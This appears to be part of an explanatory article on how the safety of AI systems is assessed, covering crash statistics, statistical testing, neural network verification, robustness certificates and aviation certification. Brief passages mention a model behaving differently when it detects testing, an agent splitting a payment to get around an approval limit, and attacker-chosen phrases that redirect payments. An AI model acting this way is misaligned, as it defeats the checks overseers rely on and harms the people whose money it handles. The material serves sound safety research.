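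For injuries, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

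The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three observed crashes, the underlying average is at most 7.8 at 95% confidence, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Mistakes in the comparison itself could matter more. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. It uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, but cannot always obtain them in time. Philip Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones.

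An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, though the difference was smaller than in Waymo's data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge for themselves which incidents a person would have reported. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

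The mileage can therefore support the claim that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where it has operated. It cannot yet support a similar claim about deaths or about driving in snow. It also provides little evidence about any particular version of the software, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. The company uses a separate assessment to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

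Koopman also argues that an overall failure rate leaves out much of what people mean by safety, such as whether the risk falls on different people than before. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the crashes where Waymo may have been at fault, its car had usually stopped in a bad place. A fleet could make many such stops and still have a low average crash rate. In one case, a car took a wrong turn onto a motorway it was not qualified to use and stopped in the right-hand lane, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get round it.

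### What scale does to rare failures

Even rare failures can add up when an AI system has many users. If a language model fails in one conversation in a million and people hold a billion conversations with it, it will fail about a thousand times. A developer that tested the model on 10,000 conversations before release would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing even one failure.

Suppose the developer wanted a 95% chance of no failures in the billion conversations. The failure rate would have to be below one in 19.5 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 58 billion tests without a failure, or 58 for every real conversation. This ratio is the same for any number of conversations, so a developer cannot use testing alone to promise that there will be no failures over a period longer than the test.

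### Independent trials, real use and an unchanged system

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are questionable for AI systems.

Trials are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. To get three million invoices, the laboratory might write 3,000 by hand and have a program make 1,000 variants of each with different names and amounts. If the agent handles all the variants of an invoice the same way, the laboratory has in effect run only 3,000 trials and can claim only a failure rate below one in a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deals with one form of dependence by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. To use its calculations, the assessor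 still needs some idea of how strong the dependence is.

Failures can also cluster after release, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed. An average failure rate per mile doesn't measure the risk that the whole fleet will fail on the same day.

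Tests resemble real use only if they are a random sample of the inputs the system will meet. The bank can reasonably start with last year's email, but its suppliers may write differently next year, perhaps because they have begun to use AI agents themselves. Sampling is harder for the developer of a general-purpose language model, because users invent new uses after release and nobody has a list to sample from. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

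The system has to stay the same throughout the trials because the results apply only to the version tested. At 10,000 emails a day, the bank would need 300 days to collect three million faultless trials. If its supplier replaces the model every four weeks, each version handles only 280,000 emails. Handling all of them without a mistake would show that the failure rate is below about one in 93,000. The agent could run for ten years without a mistake, and the bank would still not have shown that the current version meets its requirement. Even with a fixed model, the system can effectively change if the agent keeps notes from earlier tasks or relies on websites that other people edit.

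### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even a long series of tests without a failure is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a phrase makes the agent pay the wrong account, and that phrase appears by chance in one email in 100 million. Three million randomly chosen test emails have about a 3% chance of including it, so the agent will probably pass. It would be correct to claim that the agent fails on fewer than one in a million ordinary emails, even though an attacker could cause the failure by using the phrase deliberately.

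Running more tests barely helps, because there are so many possible messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words. If the agent mishandled only one in a billion of them, an attacker would still have 10⁷¹ to choose from.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use anything the assessor knew before the tests. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it as results arrive. They can estimate how likely the agent is to meet the requirement, which is what most people want to know. The 95% in the rule of three is instead how often the test would catch an agent that does not meet the requirement.

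The difficulty is choosing the prior. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the assessor's initial assumptions, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that this can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer.

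For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any tests, that the bank's agent fails less than once in ten million tasks. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in ten million and a 10% chance that it is just above one in a million. After n clean tests, the odds that the agent meets the requirement are 9 × e^(0.9n/1,000,000) to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, then takes about 830,000 clean tests instead of three million.

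An assessor who is only 50% sure at the start needs 3.3 million tests, so the method saves no testing, while one who is 95% sure needs no tests. The method makes good use of strong earlier evidence, but that evidence has to be available first.

Engineers have applied the method to driverless cars. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required test driving to a feasible amount. Earlier versions of the method, meant for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, assumed no failures during testing, so the 2019 work on road testing extends it to systems that do fail.

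Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers have strong enough evidence to be 95% confident that a program contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing. Without that prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 9% chance. Most of the improvement comes from the engineers' prior confidence, because in the worst case the test reduces the chance of a failure in those 10n hours only from 5% to 3.6%.

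A manufacturer can also build up its evidence in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Before the first sale, it demonstrates enough safe hours for the first year, when few copies are in use, rather than a billion. If those copies run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and the first year's record then helps to justify a second year of use. Koopman objects that early customers bear more of the risk, and accepts the approach only when the manufacturer has good reasons for confidence at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the early risk is greater but consider it ethical as long as it is tolerable from the beginning.

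For conventional software, the initial confidence comes from examining the design. An assessor of the bank's agent cannot get it that way, but might use the previous model's record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods for reusing evidence after a software change, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for a small repair to a program but much harder to justify for a newly trained model, which may be better on average and still be worse on the emails that matter.

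### Testing where failures are likely

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose one email in a thousand announces a change of bank account, and the bank thinks that nearly all wrong payments come from these. If the agent mishandles at most one in a thousand of them, they will cause at most one wrong payment per million emails overall. The laboratory can show that the agent meets this limit with 3,000 tests on such emails instead of three million on ordinary ones.

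The 3,000 tests don't cover the other 999 emails in every thousand. If the bank is wrong about where the failures come from, the tests will miss them, and checking the remaining emails by random sampling would again take about three million tests. Stress tests find failures efficiently, but to get a failure rate for the whole system from them, the bank needs a good reason to believe that the cases it left out are safe.

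Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and accelerated testing for similar reasons. Waymo has since reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such results can provide some evidence about deaths before driverless cars have driven enough real miles to do so, provided that the simulation is accurate and the cars do not cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

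Researchers are trying to deliberately produce examples of rare misbehaviour by language models. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that generate realistic transcripts in which a model misbehaves in a particular way, such as swearing or switching languages. It measures how realistic and varied the transcripts are, and how many runs of the model each method needs. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which runs the original model repeatedly, keeps the transcripts in which it misbehaves, and trains a copy of the model on them. For behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, collecting 100 transcripts this way would take about 100 million runs. The benchmark also defines each behaviour as a text pattern that a program can recognise, and nobody has such a pattern for an agent that quietly splits an invoice.

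### Forecasting from smaller samples

Ordinary tests record only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates, for each query, the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 would almost certainly produce no failure in a single test, but it is a warning sign if most other queries have a probability of one in a billion.

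The researchers then look at the highest probabilities in the sample. The highest value rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they can extend the trend to a larger number of queries. Hydrologists similarly estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or seeking power across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

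At that ratio, a developer could use a million test queries to forecast what will happen in a billion. This method needs far fewer queries than the rule of three, but it gives a forecast rather than a bound. The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the data, and it could be wrong if the sample misses a rare kind of query. The test queries also have to resemble the real ones, so a forecast based on ordinary users would not hold for attackers. Finally, the developer has to specify a behaviour before estimating its probability, so the method is more useful for known dangers than for misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

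## What can be proved mathematically about a neural network?

Each test covers one input, so even three million tests leave almost every possible input untried. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as algebra did for y = x². For neural networks, researchers have mostly tried to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, with radius r, if its output stays correct for every input within distance r of it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest in this property to the discovery that even the most accurate networks lack it. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the label the network gives it.

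Researchers measure the distance in two main ways. The maximum distance is the largest change to any one number in the input. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.01 gives a maximum distance of 0.01 and a Euclidean distance of about 0.55.

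### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network helps the bank's agent decide whether to pay an invoice. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's score is 2h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the agent pays if the score is positive. For x = 1.0 and y = 0.5, the hidden units are 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is 1.5 and the agent pays.

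Interval bound propagation can prove that the agent would also pay for similar inputs. It replaces each number with a range and works out the range of every later number in turn:

| Quantity | Inputs vary by up to 0.1 | Inputs vary by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| y | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| x − y | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
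| Score, according to the method | 0.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 3.3 |
| Score, true range | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

When the inputs vary by up to 0.1, the score is at least 0.9, so the agent always pays. When they vary by up to 0.3, the lower bound is −0.1 and the proof fails, even though the true score never drops below 0.4. This happens because the method combines the lowest h₁, which occurs only when y is high, with the lowest h₂, which occurs only when y is low, and no single input gives both. Around this input point, the method can prove any radius below 0.25, while the true limit is 0.5.

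The ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. A successful proof is therefore valid, but a failed attempt is not evidence of a fault. In a deep network the excess width builds up from layer to layer, so developers who want useful bounds usually have to account for them when training the network.

### Exact verification

When a proof fails, a verifier can often succeed by splitting the problem. In the example, it can consider values of y from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 separately. Interval bounds then give a lowest score of 0.3 for the first half and 0.2 for the second, so the agent pays in both. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits the problem, bounds each part, and splits any undecided part again. The verifier can also split on a hidden unit, by separating the inputs that make the unit zero from those that make it positive. An exact verifier will eventually either prove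 the property or find an input that violates it.

Exact verification can take a very long time. Each hidden unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

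One of those problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or c". A neural network can encode this problem. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the hidden unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is positive only when the condition fails. Other units can reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that can decide whether the network ever produces a certain output can therefore also solve the original problem.

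NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. In July 2026, 13 verifiers competed on 3,373 problems in the main track of an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The contest included 100 logical puzzles of the kind just described, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the verifiers solved them all.

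| Networks | Weights | Time limit per problem | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (image classifiers with an architecture like that of language models) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Large image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

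The difficulty of verifying a network depends only partly on its size. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change, which keeps the ranges narrow. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they multiply and rescale their internal numbers in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU.

Training a network for verification helps, though the proofs can still take too long. The most accurate of six classifiers trained this way labelled 85.4% of a set of small test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that 60.3% of the pictures kept their correct label when every colour value changed by up to 2/255, or two brightness levels. For another 14.3% it found no answer within 1,000 seconds, so the true figure is between 60.3% and 74.6%. For a narrower network, it proved 66.0% and left 6.6% undecided, which puts the true figure between 66.0% and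 72.6%. This range lies within the first network's, so the results do not show which network is more robust.

Verifiers are programs and may have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT had given ten incorrect answers elsewhere, but the organisers could not easily check these 200 because the designers had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds numbers, so a result close to the boundary may not hold for the network in use. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

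### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach is to limit how much the output can change when the input moves. If moving the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the score by at most K × d, then K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The score therefore cannot reach zero unless the input moves by at least the score's original value divided by K.

For the toy network, K is √2 for the first layer times √5 for the second, which gives √10, or about 3.16. ReLU adds no factor because it never increases a distance. The score of 1.5 therefore guarantees a radius of 1.5/3.16, or about 0.47, which is close to the true Euclidean limit of 0.5. The bound is close here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In most networks, multiplying the layers' constants gives a much looser bound.

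Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers of up to two billion weights from layers that preserve distances in this way. They trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their largest model had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Its certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are labelled correctly and have a certificate reaching the stated radius, was 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy. These networks could be so large for verified ones only because the researchers designed the whole network around the proof, so the method cannot simply be used to certify an existing model.

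### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to the picture many times, has the network label each noisy copy, and returns the label with the most votes. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability p, which must exceed one half, the result of the vote stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

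r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number z for which a normally distributed value has probability p of being less than z standard deviations above its mean. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this formula in 2019, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) builds on it.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. This radius comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 1.16. If an attacker moves the picture by less than that, more than half of the copies still fall on the winning side.

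Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling and has the same statistical limits as testing. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then p is at least 0.9865 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only 1.60, and a hundred times as many copies, all agreeing, would raise it only to about 2.2. At this confidence level, up to about a thousand in a million such certificates could be wrong.

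Certifying one small picture with 10,000 copies took Sun and colleagues 14 seconds on a powerful graphics card. A service that certified a million pictures a day would need about 163 of these cards running day and night.

Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues give these certified accuracies for an existing classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories:

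| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

A developer who wants any certificates at a radius of 2 must therefore accept an accuracy below 50%. Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by training a second network to choose the noise level for each picture. This choice must also be robust, so they smooth the second network too and use the smaller of the two radii. After further training of the classifier, their system reached a certified accuracy of 70.5% at radius 0, 45.3% at 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0.

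On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of 52.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. But LipNeXt's guarantee carries no risk of sampling error and needs no noisy copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. For input changes whose sizes add up to no more than 3, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. The approximation can differ from the network, so a result about the approximation guarantees something about the network only if somebody has also bounded the difference.

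### From pictures to language

Language is harder because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. One set of problems in the verification contest concerns classifiers for messages to chatbots, including medical questions. The designers paraphrased each message in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and defined a box containing all these lists. The verifier had to show that a small network classified every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662.

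A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof does not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and it applies only to the small network of about 4,000 weights, not to the language model that produced the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to a complete language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights. It aims to show that the model's choice of next word (or part of a word) stays the same when its embeddings change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of cases. However, it relies on a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 because the lower value had let through some incorrect certificates. With the higher value, they found no errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is useful test evidence but not a proof.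 By the rule of three, 450 independent checks would show an error rate below about 0.7%, but these came from only 150 different samples.

### Do these guarantees amount to security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the mathematics of robustness certificates but argue that the certificates do not yet make a model secure. They think that describing certificates as guarantees could lead users to neglect other protections.

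One reason is that the certified neighbourhoods are small. In a 32 × 32 picture, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 is enough for every colour value to change by about five brightness levels out of 255, but not for a single pixel to turn from black to white, which is a distance of 1.73. Verifiers can also handle changes with a clearer physical meaning, but the ranges are again tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 contest concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

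Cullen and colleagues also point out that an input can be certified even after an attacker has changed it. Suppose the true inputs for an invoice are x = 0.4 and y = 0.4, which give the toy network a score of −0.2, so the agent should refuse to pay. A fraudster changes them to 1.0 and 0.5. The agent now pays, and the verifier correctly certifies the decision for changes of up to 0.3. The certificate is the same as for an honest invoice with those values, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same answer, not that the answer is right. For example, a network that approved every invoice would have an unlimited certified radius.

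This objection is weaker if something limits the attacker. If nobody can change either input by more than 0.3, the fraudster could not have moved x from 0.4 to 1.0. More generally, when the certified radius is at least as large as any possible tampering, the original input must have the same label as the one received. Any tampering therefore did not change the label, even if the bank cannot tell whether it took place. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the label stays constant in this case, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

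A certificate's value therefore depends on its threat model, which attackers do not have to respect. A certificate for one kind of distance may offer little protection against changes measured by another. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, a certified Euclidean radius of 1.16 does not cover an attacker who changes every value by six brightness levels. Rotating a picture slightly or moving it sideways can change many pixels by far more, while a person still sees the same scene. The certificates described here also do not cover theft of the model or back doors planted during training. An attacker who can read the certificates can even use them to rule out places to search for a successful attack.

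Defenders of certificates can reply that partial protection is better than none. New attacks have often defeated defences that developers announced against known ones, whereas a valid certificate rules out attacks within its radius, including those nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues accept that this is an improvement, but worry that buyers and managers will read "certified" as a promise about the whole system. Defenders could also reply that the research is meant for specialists, who understand the limits, but Cullen and colleagues answer that the specialists' customers may not understand them.

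A certificate is more useful when the attacker has to stay close to a genuine input. Someone who alters a scanned cheque may need to keep the changes small so that a clerk does not notice, and a certificate with a large enough radius would make the fraud much harder. A fraudster who emails the bank's AI agent can write whatever he likes, so a guarantee about slight variations of an honest email does very little to stop him.

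### The specification gap

Local robustness means that the label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than r. Verifiers can prove it because this definition is exact and refers only to the network's inputs and outputs. Other useful properties are just as precise. For example, the bank might require that a higher income never lowers a credit score if everything else is equal. In the verification contest, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties of a set of networks used in databases and video streaming, and some of those properties were of this kind.

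The claim "the agent does no harm" is different because it depends on more than the network. Even "the agent never pays the wrong account" depends on who owns the account, which is a fact about the world. Harm also depends on what happens after the payment and on whose interests count. If the bank substitutes a list of forbidden actions, the proof covers only those actions.

Conventional software can have the same problem, but its setting is often easier to describe. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have checked mathematically against a formal specification. The proof can rely on a fixed, known model of the machine that runs the program, whereas the designers of an AI system usually know only part of the environment it will act in.

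### Proofs of safety relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to describe that environment formally. It sets out a family of approaches with three components: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

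For the bank's agent, the world model might include the payment system, the suppliers' accounts and the ways emails can be false. The specification might allow at most one wrong payment in a million. The world model has to describe only the effects that matter to the specification. Where the designers are unsure, the model should, if possible, include more possibilities than can really occur, so that the guarantee is conservative.

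The guarantee still depends on the world model being right. Suppose the proof shows that the agent makes at most one wrong payment in a million if the model is accurate. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model is wrong about a given payment, perhaps because a fraudster has altered the supplier's records, the bank can be sure only that the overall failure rate is at most about one in a thousand. To guarantee a lower rate, the bank would have to check the model against the world, which has the same problems as testing.

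Supporters hope that AI systems can learn suitable models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a simplified symbolic description of their environment while they learn to predict it. A verifier could reason about this description, and the agent would measure how far the description departs from its observations. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes, remembers or expects can still lead to an unsafe decision. For example, an agent could predict ordinary invoices almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rare ones that a criminal has prepared.

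Some critics think the whole aim is unachievable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several objections, including that nobody has a complete physical model of how an agent's actions lead to their results. Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that a partial model is enough for a narrow specification. That seems right for a machine in a closed factory, where designers can list most of what could happen. It is much less convincing for an assistant that writes to millions of people, because the model would have to predict what those people do next.

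*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verifier has a limited capacity to describe the cases it judges, so some cases will contain too much information for it to certify, however powerful the computer. This rules out a verifier that recognises every safe system. Developers could manage without one by building only systems they can verify, though they might then have to give up more capable systems that are safe but have no available proof.

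### When AI writes the proofs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that a powerful AI could find the necessary proofs and a simple program could check them, so people would not have to find or even understand the proofs themselves. They suggested that the checker could be a few hundred lines of code written by people, who would need to understand only those lines and the specification. They also considered it unreasonable to dismiss the possibility of a breakthrough in automated proof. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems.

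The bank would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a checker rejects any invalid step. Machine checking can also expose human mistakes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-examined AuditVotes, a published smoothing method that discards some noisy copies before the vote. The AuditVotes theorem calculates the radius from the winning label's share of the remaining copies, but its proof concerns the share of all copies. If the method keeps half the copies and 99% of those agree, the two shares are 99% and 49.5%. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, have published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

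AI can also help to write verifiers. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 contest, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

Even with better AI provers, proofs about large networks may still require a great deal of computation. A mathematical theorem often has a short statement and a structure that a clever argument can exploit. A claim about a trained network involves millions or billions of weights that follow no known pattern, and even the shortest proof may have to work through an enormous number of cases. A better AI prover could find a short proof only if one exists. Better provers may therefore help first with the ordinary software around the network, such as the program that limits what an agent can do.

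The specification also has to be right, and a proof checker cannot establish that. If someone types a range of inputs as "from 0.8 to 0.7", the range is empty, so any claim about every input in it is true and a checker would accept the proof. Simple checks can catch that mistake, but others are harder to spot. A proof that the bank's agent makes no payment above £10,000 without recorded approval would still hold if the agent split the £12,000 invoice into two payments. Adding a daily limit for each supplier would not prevent this, because the agent could make the second payment the next day.

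## How have aviation authorities approved neural networks?

Aviation authorities certify aircraft software mainly under DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. It sets objectives for developers and describes the activities and records that demonstrate compliance (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). Neural networks fit this standard badly, but the FAA has agreed on a way to approve at least one.

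### How authorities assess ordinary software

Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the worst outcome sets the assurance level, and the level determines how much the developer has to do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
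| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | Every decision, going both ways |
| C | Major, such as much smaller safety margins | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 26 | The main requirements, but no set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At the higher levels, the developer breaks the main requirements down into detailed ones and links each piece of code to the requirement it serves. The developer must remove or justify any code without such a link. The developer also writes tests from the requirements and measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

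Suppose the software must sound an alarm if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either below 500 feet or has its throttle closed. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and one test that sets off the alarm does this. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four of the eight possible combinations.

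Measuring coverage helps to find behaviour that isn't in the requirements. If a programmer has left in a line that silences the alarm on training flights, tests based on the requirements will probably never run it. The measurement reveals the untested line, and somebody has to explain why it is there.

Most of this evidence concerns how people developed the software. Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a numerical failure rate for a program, and DO-178C does not claim that it does. Authorities accept this kind of evidence because testing alone cannot establish the failure rates they require.

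### Why neural networks break the method

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a September 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why structural coverage is almost useless for a neural network. The network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. In the tiny invoice network with two hidden units, one test with the inputs 1.0 and 0.5 runs every calculation but doesn't reveal that the network refuses to pay when the inputs are 0.4 and 0.4.

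Tracing also fails, because a weight of 0.37 in the middle of a network contributes a little to many outputs and serves no particular requirement, whereas an engineer can say which requirement the alarm code serves. The requirements themselves may also be incomplete, since people often use machine learning because they cannot write down the rule they want. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) points out that it is hard to capture a model's complete behaviour when, for example, its training data consist of millions of images.

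Developers train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small computer in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so evidence about the trained network may not hold for the one in the aircraft.

The FAA's machine-learning page, *Technical Discipline*, states that assuring the safety of machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, disagreed at an industry panel that Evans (2025) reported on in *Certifying the Future*. Ford saw no need to "reinvent assurance", because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they have implemented it. His position is reasonable at level D, which requires neither structural coverage nor links between individual lines of code and detailed requirements, so the parts of DO-178C that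 don't work for neural networks hardly matter. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* therefore argues that a learned component can meet the level D objectives. The FAA's position is reasonable from level C upwards, where the developer needs other evidence in place of the structural coverage figure.

### The cruise altitude network

Collins chose a level D function for its first attempt, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. This altitude depends on quantities such as the aircraft's weight, the wind and the air temperature. A conventional algorithm can calculate it but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead.

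The function only gives advice. A bad suggestion might waste fuel, but the pilot can ignore it and still fly safely. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company chose such a function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without putting flights at much risk. "We started small," Ford said, adding that the goal was to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

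Collins began with a white paper in three main parts. The first described the network's design, intended use and operational domain. The second covered the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. The third gave test results to show that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

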